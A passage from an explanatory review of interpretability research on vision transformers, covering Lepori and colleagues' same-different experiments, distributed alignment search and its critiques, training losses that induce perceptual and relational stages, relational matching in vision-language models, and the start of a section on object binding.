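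Another argument, from Krishna Kumar, is that the better models bypass the CLS token. The evidence is a random walk that moves from token to token according to the attention weights. In ViT-B, the share of time the walk spends at the CLS token falls from 0.502 in the first layer to 0.004 in the last. This shows that other tokens attend little to the CLS token in late layers, but the CLS token may still attend to them, which is how it collects information for the classifier.

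Even if ViT-L does have worse geometry, its depth may not be the cause. The comparison uses three ready-made models and, as Krishna Kumar acknowledges, is correlational. Differences in training could matter a great deal, because Raghu and colleagues found that the higher layers of ViTs, especially large ones, need much more data than the lower layers to develop the representations they have after full-scale training. The ordinary ViT-L also outperformed ViT-B in two studies that trained all sizes with a common recipe, by 1.9 points in Byra and colleagues' experiments and by 1.3 in Bulat and colleagues'.

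## Same or different: finding a perceptual and a relational stage

Similarity between layers can suggest where one stage ends and another begins, but not what each stage does. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) chose the task of judging whether two objects are the same, which has two natural steps, and looked for those steps inside fine-tuned ViTs.

Every object can appear in a matching or a mismatched pair, so a model can't tell from one object's colour or shape whether the pair matches. The obvious solution is to represent each object and then compare the representations. Lepori and colleagues call these steps the perceptual and relational stages. High accuracy alone wouldn't show that a model works this way, since very different computations can produce the same answers.

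### Two tasks with coloured shapes

The simpler task is discrimination. Each image contains two objects on a white background, each with one of 16 shapes and one of 16 colours, which gives 256 possible objects. The correct answer is "same" if the objects match in both shape and colour, and "different" otherwise. For example, a red cross and a blue cross are "different". The researchers sampled each object's pixel values separately from a narrow range around its colour, so that a model couldn't succeed by comparing single pixels.

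The harder task is relational match-to-sample (RMTS), which psychologists use with children and animals. Each image contains two pairs of objects, a "display" pair in the top left corner and a "sample" pair elsewhere. The model must decide whether the two pairs show the same relation. The answer is "same" if the objects match within both pairs or within neither, even when all four objects look different. If the objects match within only one pair, the answer is "different". Many animal species can learn discrimination, but animals and children under six struggle with RMTS.

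The researchers aligned the objects with the patch grid. An object about 28 pixels wide fits inside a single patch of a model with 32-pixel patches, or inside a block of four patches in a model with 16-pixel patches. Its position within that space varies by a few pixels. Because of this alignment, they know exactly which tokens belong to which object, and all their later measurements depend on this. In a photograph, many patches contain parts of several things.

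They took Base-size ViTs with five kinds of pretraining and fine-tuned them on 6,400 images per task. They also trained one ViT from random weights. Chance is 50% on both tasks. The last column gives the discrimination models' accuracy on realistic rendered images that were not used in training.

| Pretraining | Pretraining images (millions) | Discrimination (%) | RMTS (%) | Rendered images (%) |
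|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 400 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 93.9 |
| DINOv2 | 142 | 99.5 | 98.2 | 48.0 |
| Supervised (ImageNet) | 14.2 | 97.5 | 89.3 | 53.0 |
| DINO | 1.28 | 95.6 | 87.7 | 50.9 |
| MAE | 1.28 | 98.0 | 93.4 | 52.4 |
| None | – | 80.5 | 50.1 | 49.9 |

### Scoring heads as local or global

If a model represents each object before comparing them, its early attention heads should mostly move information within an object and its later heads between objects. To test this, Lepori and colleagues gave every head a score between 0 (local) and 1 (global). For an object $o$ that covers the patches $P_o$, they measured the share of attention that leaves the object:

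$$g_o = \frac{1}{|P_o|}\sum_{t\in P_o}\;\sum_{t'\notin P_o} A_{t,t'}$$

Here $A_{t,t'}$ is the head's attention weight, and the second sum excludes the CLS token. The head's score for an image is the larger of the values for the image's objects, and its final score is the average over 1,000 images, half of them "same" and half "different".

Take an invented head and just two images, and suppose that the object tokens give no weight to the CLS token:

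| Image | Object | To its own patches | To the other object | To the background | Share leaving the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 1 | B | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 2 | A | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 2 | B | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The first image scores 0.40 and the second 0.30, so the head's score is 0.35, which makes it fairly local. Because the score uses the larger value, a head counts as local only if attention stays inside every object.

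Raghu and colleagues had measured attention distance in pixels, which can give a different result. A head that connects two adjacent objects covers a short distance but counts as global here.

A head can score high without comparing objects. One that spread its attention evenly across all 196 patches of a ViT-B/16 would score 192/196, or 0.98, because only four patches belong to the object. Attention to empty background raises the score just as much as attention to the other object. The researchers therefore also recorded the largest share of outgoing attention that any of the 12 heads in each layer gave to each kind of destination.

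### The order of the peaks

In CLIP ViT-B/16, local heads dominate the first half of the network and global heads the second half. Counting layers from 0, attention within an object is strong in layers 0 to 5 and peaks at layer 3. Attention to the other object of the pair rises gradually and peaks at layer 6 in the discrimination task and at layer 5 in RMTS. In RMTS, attention between the two pairs peaks next. This is the order one would expect if the task is solved by representing the objects, comparing them within each pair, and then comparing the pairs.

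Attention to the background peaks last, at layer 10 in the discrimination task. It starts to rise around layer 4, and after layer 6 it accounts for nearly all the attention that leaves the object tokens. Lepori and colleagues suggest that the model uses some background tokens as registers, which hold information about the whole image. The late layers are therefore "global" mainly because of attention to the background, and the evidence for a relational stage is the earlier peaks in attention between objects.

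In the CLIP model with 32-pixel patches, attention within objects and within pairs peaks at the same layers. The order is less clear in DINOv2. All kinds of attention spike in its layer 0, possibly because the researchers had to adapt its position embeddings to smaller images. They ignored that layer when locating the peaks. In RMTS, attention within objects peaks at layer 3, within pairs at layer 8, and between pairs in the last layer. The supervised ImageNet model shows the two stages loosely.

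DINO and MAE do not show separate perceptual and relational stages. Their local and global attention heads are mixed throughout the network. The ViT trained from random weights on discrimination has almost no local heads.

Lepori and colleagues suspect that the amount of pretraining data explains the difference, because DINO and MAE were pretrained on the least. This fits Raghu and colleagues' finding that large ViTs trained only on ImageNet lacked short-range heads in their lower layers. But with five pretrained models, it's hard to separate the effect of the amount of data from the effects of other differences between them. For example, CLIP also differs from DINO in its training objective, because it learned from captions.

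The order isn't necessary for good results on these images either. MAE lacks it and reaches 93.4% on RMTS, and the supervised model shows it loosely and reaches 89.3%, so there must be another way to solve most of the task.

### Swapping one property with distributed alignment search

Attention maps don't show what information the heads copy. If the early layers build object representations, then replacing an object's colour in those representations should change the model's answer to match the new colour. Copying a whole token from another image would replace the shape as well, so the test has to replace only the part of the token that encodes colour, and that part isn't known in advance.

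They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching in a transformed basis. DAS is useful because a network can spread one property over many neurons.

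Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network of two hidden neurons that outputs "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. The first layer rotates the inputs by 20 degrees, so each neuron mixes them:

$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2$$

The network answers "true" if $h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$ is positive. If we run it on (0, 1) and replace only the first input with that of (1, 1), the answer should become "true".

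Copying the first neuron's value doesn't work. For (0, 1) the hidden values are (−0.34, 0.94), and for (1, 1) they are (0.60, 1.28). Copying the 0.60 gives (0.60, 0.94), and 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the answer stays "false". But if we first rotate both vectors back by 20 degrees, they become (0, 1) and (1, 1). We then copy the first coordinate, which gives (1, 1), and undo the rotation to get (0.60, 1.28). Now 0.60 + 1.28 − 1.8 = 0.08, so the answer is "true", as intended.

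In a ViT nobody knows the right rotation, so DAS has to learn it. The version that Lepori and colleagues used works as follows:

1. The researchers write down a simple algorithm for the task. For discrimination, the algorithm extracts the shape and colour of both objects, compares the shapes and the colours, and returns "same" if both comparisons succeed.
2. They choose a variable, such as the colour of the first object, and prepare pairs of images. The "base" image is the one to edit, and the "source" image supplies the new colour. The algorithm determines what the answer should be after the swap.
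3. They run the ViT on both images up to a chosen layer and multiply the object tokens by a rotation matrix $R$.
4. A mask $m$, with one entry per coordinate, selects the coordinates to copy from the source. The others keep their values from the base.
5. They undo the rotation, put the edited token back into the base run and let the remaining layers continue.
6. If the ViT's answer differs from the algorithm's, training adjusts $R$ and $m$ but never the ViT itself.

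With $h_b$ for the base token and $h_s$ for the source token, steps 3 to 5 amount to

$$h' = R^{\mathsf T}\big[(1-m)\odot Rh_b + m\odot Rh_s\big]$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The coordinates that the mask selects form a subspace, a set of directions that can hold the property. In the original method, researchers had to choose the size of this subspace themselves. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version that learns it. Lepori and colleagues also learn the mask. It starts with values between 0 and 1 and ends with only zeros and ones, and a penalty discourages it from selecting more coordinates than necessary.

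The choice of image pairs matters because it can help show whether the method copies only the intended property. For instance, the base image might contain an orange object and a brown object of the same shape, while the source image contains a brown object, and the correct answer for both images is "different". Copying only the color brown into the orange object should change the base image's answer to "same". Copying the source image's answer would leave it as "different", and so, generally, would copying the source object's shape along with its color.

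Other pairs test the reverse change, from "same" to "different". These are easier, since almost any damage to one object makes it different from the other. Success on both kinds of pair is therefore stronger evidence than success on same-to-different pairs alone.

In CLIP ViT-B/16, the swaps succeed in the early layers for both tasks. Shape and colour occupy separate subspaces there, and the researchers could edit one without disturbing the other, a property they call disentanglement. From layer 5 on, swaps in the object tokens do no better than chance. DINOv2 gives similar results, but the other models, including the supervised one, separate shape and colour less well.

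The swap may fail at layer 5 because the model has already copied shape and colour to other tokens, which the swap leaves unchanged. The object tokens may still contain both properties. In the discrimination task, attention between the objects doesn't peak until layer 6, so the useful transfer of information probably begins before the peak. The two measures give the same order of events but not the same exact boundary between the stages.

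### Could the search find a subspace that the model doesn't use?

DAS selects directions because they change the output in the desired way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such directions may play no part in the model's normal computation. Their simplest example is a network that copies a number $x$ to its output through three hidden units:

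$$(h_1,h_2,h_3) = (x,\,0,\,x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3$$

Only $h_3$ carries the signal, because the first unit varies with $x$ but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

Now we take $x = 1$ as the base and $x = 5$ as the source, and swap the component along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. We'd expect the same output if we had replaced $x$, yet $h_3$ hasn't changed. The swap used the variation in $h_1$ to activate $h_2$, a pathway that is inactive in every normal run.

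Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in the language model GPT-2 Small, on a task where it must choose between two names. They searched for information about the order of the names at two places in the model and measured how much of its preference for the correct name was removed by swapping that information at each place. At 100% the preference is gone, and above that it reverses.

| Swap | Inside an MLP | In the residual stream |
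|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without the part that later components ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

The direction inside the MLP depends heavily on a part that has no effect in normal runs, and swapping the entire MLP activation doesn't help at all. The direction in the residual stream passes both checks. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, where no earlier component has a connection that bypasses the swap at that token, and confirming the result with further tests.

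Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They show that the critics' test can reject a correct explanation by applying it to $h_3$, the unit that everyone agrees carries the signal in the three-unit network. Removing the part of this direction that does not affect the output reduces the effect of the swap by 80%, so the output becomes 1.8 instead of 5.

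Wu and colleagues also point out that the MLP direction in GPT-2 changed the model's choice in only 4.2% of cases, which they count as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues consider a shift in preference meaningful even when the choice stays the same, because several components may contribute to the choice.

The dispute is partly about what counts as a unit of explanation. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that a change of coordinates can make the "wrong" direction in their small network look like the right one. They rely on the assumption that real components, such as MLPs and attention heads, have distinct roles. But neither side's argument gives much reason to doubt a large effect in the residual stream, where Lepori and colleagues applied DAS.

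Another worry is that a flexible enough search could succeed on almost any network. Geiger and colleagues tested this on networks with random weights that performed at chance. DAS couldn't improve on chance in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports that sufficiently complex non-linear maps achieve near-perfect swaps even in models that can't do the task. Linear maps came close to perfect only in the fully trained model. The rotation Lepori and colleagues used is linear, which limits this risk.

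They also tested the swaps on images that they had not used to train the rotation. For models with four patches per object, they trained one shared rotation and mask and shuffled the source object's patches, so that the top left patch might receive information from the bottom right one. A swap can then work only if each patch token holds information about the whole object.

As a control, they copied from the wrong object in the source image. This produced the intended answer no more often than chance, whereas it might have worked if shape and colour were spread over all tokens.

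The control shows that the information belongs to a particular object, but it can't rule out a silent pathway, because in the three-unit network a swap from the wrong source would also produce the wrong number. The comparison between models is better evidence. An equally flexible search worked less well on DINO, MAE and the ViT trained from random weights, so flexibility alone can't explain its success on CLIP.

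The image pairs are a weaker test for RMTS than for discrimination. In about half the cases, the source image already had the answer that the swap should produce, so copying that answer would have been enough to succeed. Lepori and colleagues suggest that this may explain why success stays around 50% in the deeper layers of the RMTS models. Success at that rate is therefore not evidence that those layers represent shape and colour separately.

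### Comparing colours that don't exist

A model could solve the discrimination task by memorising which of the 256 objects match. A more general comparison would also work for colours and shapes that are new to the model. Lepori and colleagues tested for such a comparison by writing new vectors into the subspaces that DAS had found.

To turn "different" into "same", they took two objects that differed only in colour and gave both the same invented colour vector. To turn "same" into "different", they gave the two objects different invented vectors. They made the vectors in four ways:

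| Method | How the new vector arises | Result in CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Sum of the vectors of two real objects | Works best |
| Interpolation | Average of the vectors of two real objects | Works somewhat |
| Sampling | Each coordinate drawn separately from the range of real values | Limited success |
| Random | Each coordinate drawn from a standard normal distribution | Fails |

All the methods worked best in layers 2 and 3. Added vectors worked, so the comparison doesn't depend on a memorised list of objects, but it isn't fully general because random vectors failed. Lepori and colleagues call it "somewhat abstract".

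The gap between addition and interpolation seems odd at first, because the sum of two vectors points in the same direction as their average and is only twice as long. One possible explanation is that averages lie half as far apart as sums, so the model may fail to distinguish two different averages.

In models with four patches per object, the added and averaged vectors kept the differences between the patches, while the sampled and random methods wrote the same vector into all four. A real object may never produce four identical colour or shape vectors, which makes the failures harder to interpret. The repeated vectors are probably not the main reason for the failures, because the CLIP model with 32-pixel patches, where each object has only one token, gave broadly similar results.

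The other models, including those without a clear sequence of stages, also behaved largely like CLIP in this test. A model can therefore tolerate new colours and shapes to some degree without having two stages.

### "Same" and "different" as directions

RMTS allows a stricter test of abstraction because the model must judge each pair before giving its final answer. That judgement would be abstract if the model represented it the same way for two red crosses as for two blue stars.

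Geiger and colleagues had already found such a judgement in a small network that received four vectors instead of an image. The network had to decide whether $(w = x) = (y = z)$, which is the RMTS task without images. Using DAS, they swapped the results of the two inner comparisons and got the predicted answer in up to 100% of cases. When they then looked for the identity of $w$ within the directions for "$w = x$", their success was close to chance, so the network had stored the relation itself and not just the two objects.

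For the ViTs, Lepori and colleagues used a simpler method. At each layer, they trained a linear probe to read from the tokens of a pair whether its two objects matched. The probe's weights provide one direction for "same", $d_{\text{same}}$, and one for "different", $d_{\text{diff}}$. The researchers then added the opposite direction to the tokens of a pair:

$$h' = h + d_{\text{diff}} \quad\text{for a matching pair}, \qquad h' = h + d_{\text{same}} \quad\text{for a mismatched pair}$$

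For example, if both pairs match, the correct answer is "same". Adding $d_{\text{diff}}$ to one pair should make the model treat that pair as mismatched and change its final answer to "different".

In CLIP, the probe is most accurate around layer 5 and remains accurate up to the last layer. Adding the direction at layer 5 reliably changes the answer, but the effect drops sharply in deeper layers. As a control, the researchers added the direction that a pair already had, such as $d_{\text{same}}$ for a matching pair. This had little effect, so the change in the answer doesn't come simply from disturbing the tokens.

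A single direction works for pairs with many different shapes and colours, which is good evidence that CLIP forms an abstract judgement. The timing also fits the attention results, since attention within pairs peaks at layer 5 in this task and attention between pairs comes afterwards. The model has probably passed the judgement on by the deeper layers, so that the copy in the object tokens no longer matters.

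Using the probe alone, a researcher could have placed the judgement anywhere from layer 5 to the end. Huang and Chang found the same kind of gap in their counting model, where the count could still be read from late object tokens that no longer influenced the answer.

The test also works very well in DINOv2, but much less well in DINO, MAE and the supervised model. Adding the direction at half or double strength made little difference in DINO and the supervised model. The researchers conclude that these models don't use one abstract representation of "same" and one of "different". That may be right, but a probe's direction isn't always the one the network uses, so optimising the direction for its effect on the answer might have found such representations.

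### Realistic images and the limits of the result

White backgrounds and patch-aligned shapes are far from ordinary vision, so Lepori and colleagues also rendered 1,024 realistic images with the 3D program Blender. Each shows two objects, from a set of 16, on a table in a sunlit room. The objects appear at random rotations and from four camera angles, and one may partly hide the other. They tested the discrimination models on these images without further training.

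CLIP reached 93.9%. Its attention within objects again peaked at layer 3, between objects at layer 6 and to the background at layer 10, so the order of these peaks probably does not depend on the artificial images. Attention to the background was higher from the start, probably because the scenes contain more detail.

DINOv2 showed a similar but looser sequence of stages on the rendered images, yet it scored only 48%, no better than guessing. A model can therefore pass through the two stages and still get the comparison wrong. Its object representations may work poorly for unfamiliar objects, or its comparison may fail when the viewpoint changes. Attention patterns can't show which explanation is right, and the check on rendered images covered only attention, not the swaps or the added directions.

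The evidence for two stages is strongest for CLIP and DINOv2 after fine-tuning on simple shapes. In these models, changing the representation of an object's shape or colour in the early layers changes the answer as expected if the model is comparing the objects. Changing the represented judgement about a pair also changes the answer accordingly. Attention within objects peaks before attention between them. The evidence doesn't show that the same models use these stages before fine-tuning, or for other relations, such as which of two objects is larger.

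Lepori and colleagues report no error bars or significance tests, so small differences between models or neighbouring layers deserve little weight. The exact boundary between the perceptual and relational stages also depends on the model. In DINOv2 on RMTS, attention within pairs peaks at layer 8 (the ninth layer, counting from zero). Jacobs and colleagues divide DINOv2 into two blocks of similar layers at an earlier point, after the seventh layer.

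Finding the stages in successful models also does not show whether they cause the success. Testing this requires training models with and without the stages, which Lepori and colleagues did by adding losses that encourage each stage.

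## Same or different: breaking and repairing each stage

Before adding any losses, Lepori and colleagues checked whether models that separate shape from colour also handle unfamiliar objects better. They fine-tuned the five pretrained ViTs, and trained one from random weights, on new images in which each of the 16 shapes came in only two colours, so the models saw 32 of the 256 possible objects. A model that has learned shape and colour separately should handle a green star even if every star in training was red or blue.

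### Separable representations and new combinations

To measure how well a model separates the two properties, the researchers repeated the swaps with distributed alignment search (DAS) and averaged the best success rate for shape and the best for colour. Models with higher averages were more accurate on both tasks, whether the test objects were familiar, new combinations of familiar shapes and colours, or entirely new. The accuracies on new combinations were:

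| Pretraining | Discrimination (%) | Match-to-sample, RMTS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 98.5 | 98.3 |
| DINOv2 | 98.5 | 94.7 |
| Supervised (ImageNet) | 95.7 | 84.0 |
| DINO | 94.7 | 85.2 |
| MAE | 94.9 | 85.3 |
| None | 76.0 | 50.0 |

Six models are too few to support much more than a hypothesis. In discrimination, the pretrained models score within four points of each other, so the trend depends heavily on the model without pretraining, which scores almost 19 points below the rest. The researchers left that model out for RMTS because it performed at chance. The remaining five form two groups, with CLIP and DINOv2 well ahead of the others. If separability were unrelated to accuracy, the two models with the most separable representations would still be the two most accurate one time in ten. CLIP and DINOv2 also had much larger pretraining sets, which could explain both their separable representations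 and their accuracy.

The separability measure also depends on accuracy. A swap succeeds only if the model gives the right answer for the edited pair, so a model that is bad at the task tends to score badly on separability. Some of the images used to train the swaps also contained combinations the model had never seen. Lepori and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the correlation less surprising.

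A later study avoids part of this problem by measuring separability without any task. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, asked how closely an encoder's output vector for an image is a sum of one vector per property. For coloured shapes, this would mean

$$z_{\text{shape, colour}} \approx u_{\text{shape}} + v_{\text{colour}}$$

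so that 16 shape vectors and 16 colour vectors would be enough to build all 256 objects. On three datasets, sums of this kind explained about 40 to 60% of the variation in the outputs of CLIP, SigLIP and DINO models, after some rescaling. The researchers then trained linear probes on 10% of the possible combinations and tested them on others. Encoders that fitted the sum better also had more accurate probes.

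Uselis and colleagues also prove that, for properties with two values, the vectors must add up as above if linear classifiers trained on any permitted selection of combinations all generalise perfectly and give the same probabilities. A change of shape must then also be at right angles to a change of colour. Real encoders meet these conditions only roughly, as the 40 to 60% shows. The study makes the link between separability and generalising to new combinations more credible, but it tested whether probes can name an object's properties, not whether a model can compare two objects. To find out whether separable representations cause better comparisons, researchers have to change the representations.

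### Two losses that encourage the stages

Lepori and colleagues did this by training ViT-B/16 models from random weights with extra losses, again on the 32 combinations. The disentanglement loss acts on the object tokens after layer 3, counting from 0. One probe has to predict the object's shape from one half of the token's 768 numbers, and another has to predict its colour from the other half:

$$L_{\text{dis}} = E\big(\text{shape},\, P_s h_{1:384}\big) + E\big(\text{colour},\, P_c h_{385:768}\big)$$

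Here $h$ is the token, $P_s$ and $P_c$ are the probes, and $E$ is the prediction error. Unlike in ordinary probing, the error also updates the ViT, so the early layers learn to put shape and colour in the halves of the token that their probes read. But the loss doesn't penalise colour information in the shape half, so it encourages separation without guaranteeing it.

The pipeline loss acts on attention. It encourages heads to attend within the same object in layers 3 to 5, and to the other object of the pair in layers 6 and 7. For RMTS, it also encourages attention between the two pairs in layers 8 and 9. These layers roughly follow the order of the peaks in CLIP. Before training, the researchers pick four, six or eight heads at random in each of these layers. If $a_{\ell,h}$ is the share of attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ sends to the intended place, the loss is

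$$L_{\text{pipe}} = \frac{1}{|\Lambda|}\sum_{\ell\in\Lambda}\Big(1-\frac{1}{|H_\ell|}\sum_{h\in H_\ell} a_{\ell,h}\Big)$$

where $\Lambda$ is the set of layers and $H_\ell$ the set of chosen heads. If the chosen heads in layer 3 send 70% of their attention within the object on average, that layer contributes 0.3. The loss doesn't specify what the heads should copy. A head could even satisfy the within-object part by letting every token attend only to itself, which would move no information at all.

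| Task | Extra loss | Training (%) | Test (%) | New combinations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | None | 77.3 | 76.5 | 76.0 |
| Discrimination | Disentanglement | 97.3 | 94.6 | 86.1 |
| Discrimination | Pipeline | 95.6 | 93.9 | 92.3 |
| RMTS | None | 49.2 | 50.1 | 50.0 |
| RMTS | Disentanglement | 53.9 | 54.4 | 54.1 |
| RMTS | Pipeline | 66.1 | 50.1 | 50.1 |
| RMTS | Both | 95.1 | 94.1 | 77.4 |

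The RMTS results suggest that the model has two separate problems, one in representing objects and one in carrying out the right sequence of comparisons. With only the disentanglement loss, which targets object representations, the model stayed near chance. The pipeline loss targets the sequence of comparisons, and on its own it helped the model learn some of its training images but do no better than guessing on the test. Test accuracy rose to 94.1% only with both losses.

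In discrimination, either loss alone is enough, which is harder to explain if only one stage is broken. A loss that repaired only the comparison shouldn't help a model whose object representations are unusable. More likely, both stages are weak in the model trained without either loss, and supporting one makes the other easier to learn. An improvement from adding a loss therefore doesn't show which stage failed in the original model.

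The discrimination results also complicate the earlier correlation. Training with the pipeline loss, which has no terms for shape or colour, gave 92.3% on new combinations, while the loss meant to separate them gave 86.1%. The probes were given only two colours per shape, so the half reserved for shape could still use colour as a clue.

### Which parts of the losses matter

The pipeline loss acts on both the perceptual and the relational stage, so its overall effect can't separate the two. Lepori and colleagues also trained RMTS models with the parts of the loss in different combinations, which gives a cleaner test:

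| Disentanglement loss | Attention parts of the pipeline loss | Test (%) | New combinations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | None | 49.4 | 50.7 |
| Yes | Within objects | 50.0 | 51.3 |
| Yes | Between pairs | 51.0 | 51.2 |
| Yes | Within pairs | 85.6 | 68.7 |
| Yes | Within pairs, between pairs | 87.7 | 76.5 |
| Yes | All three | 91.4 | 77.4 |
| No | Within pairs | 48.9 | 50.0 |
| No | All three | 50.1 | 50.1 |

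The disentanglement loss and the within-pair part are enough to reach 85.6%, and neither works without the other. This is better evidence for two points of failure than the main result, since one loss targets the object representations and the other targets the comparison. The improvement also doesn't come from adding just any two losses, because combining disentanglement with attention within objects, or with attention between pairs, left the model at chance.

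Attention within objects seems to matter least. Removing it from the full set lowered test accuracy by less than four points and accuracy on new combinations by less than one. In RMTS, then, the perceptual stage benefited mainly from guidance on what to represent and little from guidance on where to attend.

The model with all the losses scores 91.4% here and 94.1% in the main results, and the model with only the disentanglement loss scores 49.4% here and 54.4% there. Differences of a few points may therefore be noise, but the jump from about 50% to 85.6% is too large to be explained that way.

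Lepori and colleagues report the accuracy of the improved models but not whether the swaps or the added "same" and "different" directions now work in them. It is unclear whether the losses produced the same two stages as in CLIP or only made some other solution easier to find.

### Could the repair work outside the laboratory?

Both losses require information that ordinary training images lack. The disentanglement loss requires the shape and colour of the object in each token, and the pipeline loss requires knowing which patches each object covers. This information is easy to supply when the researchers draw every object inside the patch grid.

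A version of the within-object part works on photographs if someone has outlined the objects. *Learning Object Focused Attention* (Trivedy, Almalki and Latecki, 2025) uses the outlines in the COCO dataset for an extra loss that trains ViTs to attend within the same kind of object. The trained models no longer need the outlines. Replacing the backgrounds of the test photographs lowered the mean average precision of a ViT-Base by 7.0 points without the extra loss and by 2.2 points with it. But the paper's outlines mark classes, so two dogs in one picture count as a single region, and a same-different task would need to keep them separate.

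Lepori and colleagues improved only models that started from random weights. They didn't try the losses on the supervised, DINO and MAE models, which reached only 84 to 85% on new RMTS combinations, or on DINOv2, which failed on the realistic images. The experiment shows that researchers can build missing abilities into a small model during training, but not that they can repair a deployed pretrained model.

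*Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) came closer to such a repair in Qwen2-VL, a model that gives text answers about images. On a grid of 16 objects that shared colours and shapes, replacing one token's activations at layer 18 with an average from easier images raised accuracy from 59% to 70%. But choosing the average required knowing where the target object was.

### Objects and relations in vision-language models

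In *Matching Object or Relation?*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar sequence in models of this kind, which pass image features from a vision encoder to a language model. They showed each model two sample images with an invented name, such as "XXX", and asked which of two further images was also an XXX. Each sample might contain a small object, a large one and another small one. Of the two further images, the relational match repeats this pattern with new objects, while the object match reuses objects from the samples but breaks the pattern.

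This task is also called relational match-to-sample, but it differs from the 2024 version, in which Lepori and colleagues used single images with a correct answer and trained their ViTs on the task. Minegishi and colleagues used four separate images and didn't train the models. They also treated the result as a preference, because neither reading of an invented word is strictly wrong. They examined the layers of the language model, which come after the entire vision encoder, so an "early" layer in their study is not an early layer of a ViT.

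The researchers ran 729 trials in both answer orders, so a model that always says "A" scores 50%. A score well below 50% indicates a preference for familiar objects. The table gives the percentage of relational choices for some of the models:

| Model | Direct answer (%) | With step-by-step reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 26.3 | 83.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.2 | 83.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.5 | 99.9 |
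| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 50.0 | 49.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89.3 | 85.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 99.8 |

Larger models generally chose the relation more often. Adding objects to each image strengthened the preference in most of the open models, while small random changes to colours and sizes weakened it. The perfect scores are partly due to an easy set of patterns. When the samples shared only the number of objects, GPT-5.4 chose the relation in 82.5% of cases and Claude Opus 4.6 in 93.0%.

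To see how the preference develops inside the open models, Minegishi and colleagues took the vector of the last token of each image at every layer. They computed the cosine similarity for all six pairs of images and correlated the results with two ideal patterns:

| Pair of images | Relation pattern | Object pattern |
|---|---|---|
| The two samples | 0 | 0 |
| Either sample and the relational match | 1 | 0 |
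| Either sample and the object match | 0 | 1 |
| The two candidates | 0 | 0 |

In Qwen3.5-4B and 9B, the object pattern fits better in the early layers and the relation pattern in the later ones. The switch comes about 45% of the way through the 4B model and 30% of the way through the 9B model. In the 0.8B model, the object pattern fits better throughout.

Minegishi and colleagues interpret this as a competition between an object circuit and a relational circuit. The similarity scores alone don't establish that. The two ideal patterns correlate at −0.5, so a better fit to one tends to mean a worse fit to the other, even if only one process is changing. The 0.8B model also fits the explanation poorly. If the object circuit dominates at every depth, the model should usually choose the object match, but it chose each candidate half the time.

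### Patching and removing heads

Patching tests whether particular heads affect the choice. Gemma-4-26B was run once with the relational match as image A and once with it as image B. Copying one head's output at the final token from the second run into the first shows how far that head moves the model's preference from A to B. Most heads made almost no difference. Head 12 in layer 28 supported the relational choice most strongly, while head 11 in layer 12 worked against it. In five other models, the head that most strongly supported the relational choice was also in the second half of the network.

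But the two runs differ in the correct letter as well as in the position of the relational match, so a head that works out the relation would have the same effect as one that only carries a finished decision, "A" or "B", to the output. The latter is a real possibility for layer 28, since the language model has only 30 layers.

Setting the three strongest relational heads to zero reduced Gemma-4-26B's relational choices from 100% to 50% across 60 judgements. The 50% score fits better with the model losing the information it needs to choose a letter than with a competing object circuit taking over, which should have pushed the score below 50%. The same damaged model returned to 100% when it reasoned step by step, so it needs these heads only when it answers directly.

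The researchers also removed the heads while the models worked on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from pairs of coloured grids and drawing the grid that follows from it. The answer is a whole grid, so a head that only chooses between "A" and "B" shouldn't matter. They tested Gemma-4-26B on 66 puzzles and Gemma-4-31B on 80, and measured the share of correct cells because the smaller model solved only about 23% of the puzzles completely. In both models, removing the three relational heads lowered the score more than removing three random heads.

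This suggests that the heads do more than pass on a letter. But random heads are a weak control, because most heads had little effect in the patching test and the random selection excluded the five strongest of each kind. Removing three object heads would have been a stricter control. Minegishi and colleagues list that condition in their protocol, but their published comparison includes only the relational and random heads.

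## Which patches belong to the same object?

The same-different experiments kept every object inside the patch grid, so the researchers knew which tokens belonged to which object. In a photograph of two overlapping dogs, a ViT has to infer this from the image. If it represents "brown", "spotted", "sitting" and "running", but not which of these go together, its representations don't show whether the brown dog or the spotted one is sitting. Psychologists call this the binding problem.

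*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes representing which features belong together from representing which patches belong together. Most of the evidence on ViTs concerns patches. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict from two patch tokens whether the patches lie on the same object, a property they call IsSameObject.

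### Why the probe has to be quadratic

Li and colleagues compared several kinds of probe. For two tokens $x$ and $y$, the main ones compute:

| Probe | Score |
|---|---|
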